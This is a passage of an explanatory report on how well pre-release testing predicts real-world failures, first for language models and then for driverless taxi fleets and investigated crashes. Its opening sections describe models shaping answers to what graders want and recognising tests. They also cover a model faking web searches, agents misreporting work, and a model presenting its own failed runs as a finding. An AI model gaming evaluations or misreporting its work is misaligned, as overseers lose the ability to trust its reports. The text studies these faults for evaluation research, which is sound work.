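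The experiment varied what the model believed about the grader's preferences, not whether it believed it was in a test, so it doesn't measure how the late checkpoint would behave unobserved. The results also may not hold for the released o3, which had further training. But the experiment shows why a good score can be weak evidence. A model that is honest because it expects honesty to score well will pass a test of honesty, but may behave differently where nobody is scoring or the scoring is careless. Examiners who test a machine's moral judgement with unfamiliar situations face the same problem if the machine can guess which answer they want.

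Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some of these cases. In the researchers' tests for this tendency, the two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by using prompts like those real users send. Scale is still a problem, because a company may test a model on a few thousand prompts before the model answers billions.

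Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use more information from each prompt than whether the model passed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer today might still have one chance in 10,000 of producing a harmful one. The method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p of a bad output. Testers can sample many answers, or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence.
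2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of n, where one prompt in n scores at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three kinds of curve. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor.

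Suppose a line is fitted through just two points from a test of 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of a bad output, and the worst prompt in the 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000, so it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Exponent | Chance of a bad output from the worst prompt |
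|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the testers had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no failures, and from the zero-failure bound they could have concluded only that the failure rate was probably below 3 in 1,000. According to the forecast, the first 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails once in 60 attempts.

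Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further out. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model with false confidence.

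The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set it up as, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option. The average error was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the bad option the more likely choice. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

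This is good evidence that a small sample can predict a much larger one from the same source. But the prompts for both came from the same generator, so the experiments did not include a distribution shift. Choosing an option in a quiz also differs from doing what the option describes.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested how well it can forecast a new model's faults before release. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next reply, then used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of fault, such as sexual content or lying about using tools. The share of faulty replies was their forecast, which they compared with the results of the same checks on the new model's real conversations after release. The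 study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Because the conversations are real up to the last reply, they contain few signs of a test. The table shows three measurements for GPT-5.2.

| Measurement | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
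| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning discusses how somebody is overseeing or scoring it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The model often identified the conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Low rates of recognition don't prove that the model behaved naturally in the replay, but they remove the main reason to think it didn't.

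For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had updated the software after the release. They compared the replay with the company's usual test, made up of real prompts that caused trouble for earlier models. Of the 13 changes of at least 50 per cent in the frequency of disallowed content, the replay predicted the direction of 12 and the usual test predicted 7. Across 60 combinations of fault and model, including retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the logarithms of predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91.

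That correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some faults are always far more common than others. Assuming that every fault would be as frequent in GPT-5.4 as in its predecessor worked about as well overall. The replay was more useful for faults whose frequency changed by at least half, where it did better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The worst forecast was for a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use. The error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT rather than from changes in what people asked. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the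 working environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An engineer can fix a mismatch in software, but the researchers discovered the size of this one only by comparing the forecast with real use.

Replay can also reveal faults that nobody has listed. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. But this is only one example, found in retrospect, and the fault was fairly common. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

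Using the same checks before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides some errors. If the checking model misses a kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. Some checks rely on the tested model's written reasoning, so they could fail this way if future models learned to conceal their intentions there.

Because outside researchers have no access to private conversations, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95 per cent of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. These predictions are rough, but accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely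 connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work, as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they have little in common with typical agent work.

### Replaying work with tools

An agent that edits files or sends requests to other computers is harder to replay, because its next step depends on what those computers return. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

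The stand-in worked best when it had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the stand-in had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the third model could not tell them apart.

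This is a strong result for a simulator, much better than most learned world models for robots have achieved with failures. But the result depends on how much the third model could detect, and the researchers had tuned both that model and the stand-in over eight rounds. A more capable agent might detect things the third model missed.

### Benchmark scores and real work

A test can also mislead when the model does not distinguish testing from use, because the test's tasks can differ from those the model is given in use. The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results as they would a colleague's work.

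*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The round consisted of 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 65 per cent does not mean that an employer could hand over two-thirds of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of runs produced none, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A person would have had to notice the mistake and redo the analysis.

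*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. None of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so leading the index did not guarantee that a model could do the office's work acceptably.

Part of the explanation is that people build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work requiring judgement. Safety tests could have the same bias, since it is easier to score whether a model refused a request than whether it handled a delicate situation well.

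Epoch's sample is small and comes from one employer. Epoch also removed the task of making basic charts once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's work AI can already do. The Remote Labor Index, a larger comparison, also shows low but rising success. Its human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with that of a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent.

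### New tools, long tasks, groups of agents and adaptive users

Replayed conversations can include only the tools available at the time. If a new model can make payments and its predecessor could not, no old conversation contains a payment, so the tool simulator has no record to copy. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large changes of this kind. The contrastive-belief experiments are similarly limited because they mainly covered coding tasks, and a model may be alert to graders there but not in ordinary conversation.

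Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, a task of 300 steps has about a 3 per cent chance of including one. The steps are rarely independent, because an early mistake changes what follows. The ChatGPT replay regenerated only one reply, so the model always started from a situation that its predecessor had reached. The researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several turns of chat, but an agent working alone for hours could reach situations that its predecessor never reached.

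In all these studies, researchers examined one model at a time, working alone or with a person. An agent that asks for permission before deleting files is safe if a careful person replies. But another agent, perhaps a copy of the same model, may approve the request for the same mistaken reason that the first agent made it. Testers would need to run the agents together to find this out, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. This gap matters in practice because in 2026 groups of agents under test affected systems outside the test.

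Finally, users change their behavior in response to the model. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in use come from the same source as prompts in testing, but somebody who wants a harmful answer will keep trying variations and share whatever works. A prompt that only one user in 100,000 would have thought of can reach thousands of people within a day of being published. Replaying recorded conversations misses this because the people in them were reacting to an older model. Honest users change too, and may give an agent more access once they trust it.

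Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. The developer would keep estimating the chance of a bad output for incoming prompts and treat a rise in the highest estimates as a warning. Each new forecast would then use current prompts.

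## What the records of driverless fleets add to testing

A fleet record gives the number of crashes a group of vehicles had in ordinary use and the distance they drove. Unlike in simulator or track tests, nobody chooses the situations the vehicles encounter. The best records come from driverless taxis in the United States, where companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. Waymo is the only operator that also publishes detailed mileage. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

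### Making a fair comparison

Raw crash counts are misleading. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell.

A fair comparison needs a human crash rate from similar driving. Waymo calculates this rate from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

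The crash rates being compared must also count the same thing. Suppose two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts crashes per driver, so comparing it with a rate that counts each collision once would, in this example, make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

Finally, NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo counts 100 in its benchmark for every 68 in police records. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026 and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

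| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 183, 80 and 3), with the human rate taken as exact. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

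Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed study covers fewer miles but uses essentially the same method. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these with an injury (interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 per cent). It was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types.

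### Checks on the company's figures

Waymo wrote that study, files the crash reports and supplies the mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, has checked the result in a different way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced the driverless crash figures instead of adjusting the human ones. They read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 736 qualified for the study. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of those 736, even including the doubtful cases, if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

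Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower (interval 60 to 75 per cent). Its injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two comparisons differ more in San Francisco. Human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison but only 1.27 in the institute's, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city, and the institute's figures imply 76 per cent fewer. The institute found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes overall. Both benchmarks favour Waymo, but the size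 of its advantage depends a good deal on which one is used.

Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's mileage. An exaggerated total would make the company look safer, but it would have to be more than five times the real distance to explain the whole difference in injuries. The written descriptions of crashes are weaker evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the reports that operators had filed. Data on where the vehicles touched identified 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the operators' accounts. Relying on those accounts to decide who struck whom may therefore favour the operator.

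Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of Waymo's cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that an injury occurred in 28 per cent of the more severe crashes of driverless cars and 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen about as much as injuries. This is a good reply, partly because the airbag figures need no correction for unreported injuries.

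Insurance claims offer a second method. People who blame a driver for damage or injury can claim against that driver's insurer, even if nobody reported the crash to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare such claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer, so newer cars explain little of the advantage. Claims reflect fault better than crash counts do, but Waymo again took part in the study and supplied the mileage.

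### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in roughly six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

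Waymo's comparison contains three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. The middle column below gives the chance that drivers with the human rate of fatal crashes would have that many or fewer over the same distance.

| Fatal crashes | Chance at the human rate | Distance needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 136 million miles |
| 1 | 1.8% | 215 million miles |
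| 2 | 6.3% | 286 million miles |
| 3 | 15% | 352 million miles |

The mileage would already be enough to claim a lower rate than human drivers with one fatal crash or none, but not with two or three. The distance needed with no fatal crashes is about half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles because the human rate used here is about twice theirs. It is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

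That human death rate may be too high for the streets Waymo uses. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and fewer people die on slow streets. If the correct human rate were half as high, even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

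The company also can't keep driving until its figures meet the required standard. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that extending a test after seeing its result raises the chance of passing an unsafe system. The distances in the table are valid only if they were fixed before the test. Waymo has therefore driven far enough to support a claim about serious injuries, but its published figures do not yet establish one about deaths.

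### What the average can hide

If a software update caused one extra injury crash per million miles, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.67, and the new fault would account for 60 per cent of its injury crashes. The fleet would still have 56 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, arguing that dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. That argument has become weaker as the fleet has grown. Subtracting Waymo's published totals for December 2025 from those for June 2026 gives a rough record of the latest half-year. In about 100 million miles, the cars had about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. They apparently had no serious-injury crashes in that period, where human drivers would have had about 20. This half-year record is much better evidence about recent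 software than the lifetime average, although it still includes several versions.

Dividing crashes by type also helps. Waymo has 97 per cent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91 per cent lower than human drivers did. Its cars were hit from behind at a rate only 40 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

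Breaking crashes down by type can also raise false alarms, such as an apparent serious problem with reversing. If crashes that lead to a tow count as severe, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. But Jang found that every one of those driverless reversing crashes counted as severe only because the operator towed its own car, which companies do whenever a car can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

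Crash records leave out some failures. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, so if a taxi made two other drivers swerve into each other, that crash would not count. The figures also omit failures that cause no crash, such as holding up an ambulance, so the San Francisco power cut could leave them unchanged.

The record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote helpers. Waymo considers remote assistance part of the system's design, and says that an outside audit found its programme in line with good industry practice. Counting the helpers as part of the system is reasonable when comparing crash rates, but a good record with helpers available doesn't show what the cars would do if more of them requested help at once than the helpers could handle.

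### Release in stages

Companies build such records by releasing their cars gradually. At first, a trained driver sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. The company then removes the driver in a small area, watches for problems, and extends the service if the results are good enough. Otherwise, it can withdraw the cars, restrict where they drive or recall the software. This tests the cars in the open world, while the fleet's size and operational design domain limit how much harm an undiscovered fault can do.

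*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The injury rates in the table are per million miles and cover the whole period to June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles in the first year | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Human injury crashes | Waymo injury crashes |
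|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 70,000 | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 |

Waymo entered San Francisco with a record from Phoenix, where human drivers have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile as in San Francisco. That record turned out to be a good guide, since Waymo's own rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco, but nobody could have established this from the Phoenix data alone. Cities that are hard for people are also not necessarily hard for the cars. Waymo's rate is higher in Los Angeles than in either of the other cities, even though human drivers do much better there than in San Francisco. Chance may explain part of the difference in Waymo's rates.

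Each time a fleet expands, its earlier records remain valid but cover a smaller share of what people need to know. In December 2025, Waymo withheld its comparison with human drivers for Atlanta because it had too few miles there. Six months later it had 8.6 million miles and reported 87 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is strong evidence. It also reported 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but this is very weak evidence because human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

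A fleet's later miles in a city can also differ from its earlier ones. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had about eight crashes with an airbag deployment in their first 37.9 million miles and about 11 in the next 29.2 million. The rate rose from 0.21 to 0.38 per million miles. Chance could easily produce a rise of this size, but a company that monitors its fleet properly would examine the 11 crashes for a common cause rather than wait for statistical significance.

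The largest gaps in the record are conditions that Waymo has hardly driven in. Its published comparison excludes motorways, where it has only limited mileage, and none of its five cities has much snow. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter by October 2026, and noted that the company still had to show the same advantage away from its home market. Even that much driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles would provide little evidence about safety on an icy motorway.

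One company's record cannot show how safe another company's cars are. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, but stopped in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate.

### Consent and the cost of delay

One objection to staged release is that it makes everyone in the area a test subject, including people who haven't agreed to it. Doctors who test a drug normally need the consent of the people who take it. Passengers in a driverless taxi have chosen to ride in it, but a cyclist beside it has no practical way to refuse to take part. Starting with a small stage reduces the number of people involved, but it still doesn't get their consent.

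The usual reply is that people also die while deployment is delayed. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which releasing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years until they were much safer. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that Americans had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

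Based on Waymo's figures of 50 million miles a quarter and about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, a three-month pause would mean about 155 more injury crashes if people drove those miles instead. The fleet's benefit would be smaller if cheap taxis put extra traffic on the roads, as Teoh and colleagues note.

This is a strong argument for continuing a service that already has a good record. It is a weaker argument for launching one, because the calculation assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which still has to be established in the early stages. RAND's model compares slightly safer cars with much safer ones, so it does not justify releasing cars that may be more dangerous than human drivers.

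People already share the road with learner drivers without being asked, and most accept this because public authorities set the conditions. Similar conditions for driverless trials could answer much of the objection that the public never consented to them. A company would have to show good evidence before each stage, publish its miles and crashes, and let someone independent stop the trial. People living among fleets that publish no mileage lack this protection, because neither they nor independent researchers can tell whether the cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

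### Approval and reporting rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the main requirements are that a manufacturer present a safety case, run a safety management system, and demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also require continuous monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Like UL 4600, the rules thus treat safety evidence as something to keep collecting after approval.

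The forum adopted two texts. The first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is one that countries put into effect through their own laws. Canada, for example, will probably update its vehicle standards over the next few years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, sets uniform conditions for approving vehicles and lets participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

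Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. ERTICO had expected the rules to take effect in late July, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving governments six months to object. The regulation will therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The International Automobile Federation (FIA) welcomed the rules as a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

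In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets the order's criteria for harm or damage. The order originally covered any physical contact, so a scraped undercarriage could count. A third amendment, in effect since 16 June 2025, set a damage threshold closer to the one that applies to human drivers. This makes future comparisons with human drivers fairer, but counts of minor crashes from before that date can't be directly compared with later ones.

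The order still does not require companies to report how far they drive. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month, place and type of supervision, and to distinguish staff who advise a car from staff who steer it, which the present categories do not do. Cruise, for example, listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator. As a result, in the years Jang compared with human drivers, the crash reports that listed the operator as "none" included 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

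### What a good crash record implies for moral machines

Allen and colleagues argued that machines moving among the public would need some moral competence to minimize harm. Waymo's record is the strongest evidence so far that, within its domain, a machine can drive with much less harm than people cause and without explicit moral reasoning. In Moor's terms, Waymo's cars are implicit ethical agents. Their designers built in safety by keeping the cars to speed limits, having them monitor all directions and restricting where they drive. Replacing the human driver also eliminates drunk driving and phone use. These differences prevent many crashes in which the right action was clear.

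A machine ethicist can accept all this and still point to cases that barely affect a crash rate, such as deciding whether to mount a pavement to let an ambulance pass. These cases are rare enough that a fleet could handle every one badly and keep its advantage. The fleet also hands some of its hardest cases to people. Researchers could collect such cases, including those that ended without a collision, and test whether a more deliberative machine would handle them better.

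## Investigated failures that testing did not reveal

Investigators reconstruct a single failure from recordings, software logs and interviews, which provides detail that a crash rate does not. Their findings help to show what the developers had tested, what was different when the machine failed, whether anybody had specified the right response, and whether moral judgement in the machine would have helped.

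### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated.

Uber's test cars had driven an 11-mile route about 50,000 times before one of them hit a pedestrian on it, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The woman was crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators had met other pedestrians doing that, and Uber had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. But its software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among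 a pedestrian's possible goals.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software then had to label her, because it predicted an object's path partly from its type.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
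| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the pedestrian's label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object each time, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

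The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had good reason to expect inattention, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. But it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

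Moral judgement would have been of little use for most of those 5.6 seconds, because the software never identified the object as a pedestrian. It might have helped at the end, because Uber's rule treated all unavoidable collisions alike. Winfield's consequence engine scores the harm in each outcome, so a version that took account of speed would prefer a slow collision to a fast one. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as hard as the software allowed for the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 miles an hour.

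The Volvo came with automatic emergency brakes that could detect pedestrians and would brake even when they could only make a crash less severe. Uber had switched them off during automated driving because their radar could interfere with Uber's radar and the car had no way to choose between two sets of braking commands.

### A person under a car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

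Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise issued a software recall affecting 950 vehicles because, in its words as quoted by NHTSA, a car might pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". In this case, Cruise wanted the car to stay still, so the car had to recognize an exception to the usual rule.

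Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified. The car failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

A machine that has classified a collision as another vehicle clipping its side has no moral problem to consider. But the car had detected a person and then lost track of her, and most human drivers in that position would get out and look before moving. Good moral judgement might include this caution, but a rule could also provide it by forbidding the car to move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone who was near it. The rule is easy to write now, but a tester could have discovered the need for it beforehand only by imagining another vehicle throwing somebody under the car.

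The case also makes it harder to choose a default response, because the car did harm by moving out of the way, whereas Waymo's cars did so by standing still in the San Francisco power cut.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Lawmakers had therefore specified the right response, and buses collect children at known times on known streets. Waymo's cars still repeatedly drove past them:

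- On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.
- On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas, about software updates. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.
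- On 1 December there was another, which the district took as proof that the changes had not worked, as Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports.
- On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall. It said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.
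- On 12 and 14 January 2026, Waymo's cars passed stopped buses again. NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, by which time the district had documented 23 violations, Education Week (2026) reported.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the district's statement that, in one of these incidents, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road.

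The violations continued after the fixes, but they may have become rarer. The district counted five in about two weeks after Waymo's letter and four in the next nine weeks. But those nine weeks included the winter holidays, and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered may have changed.

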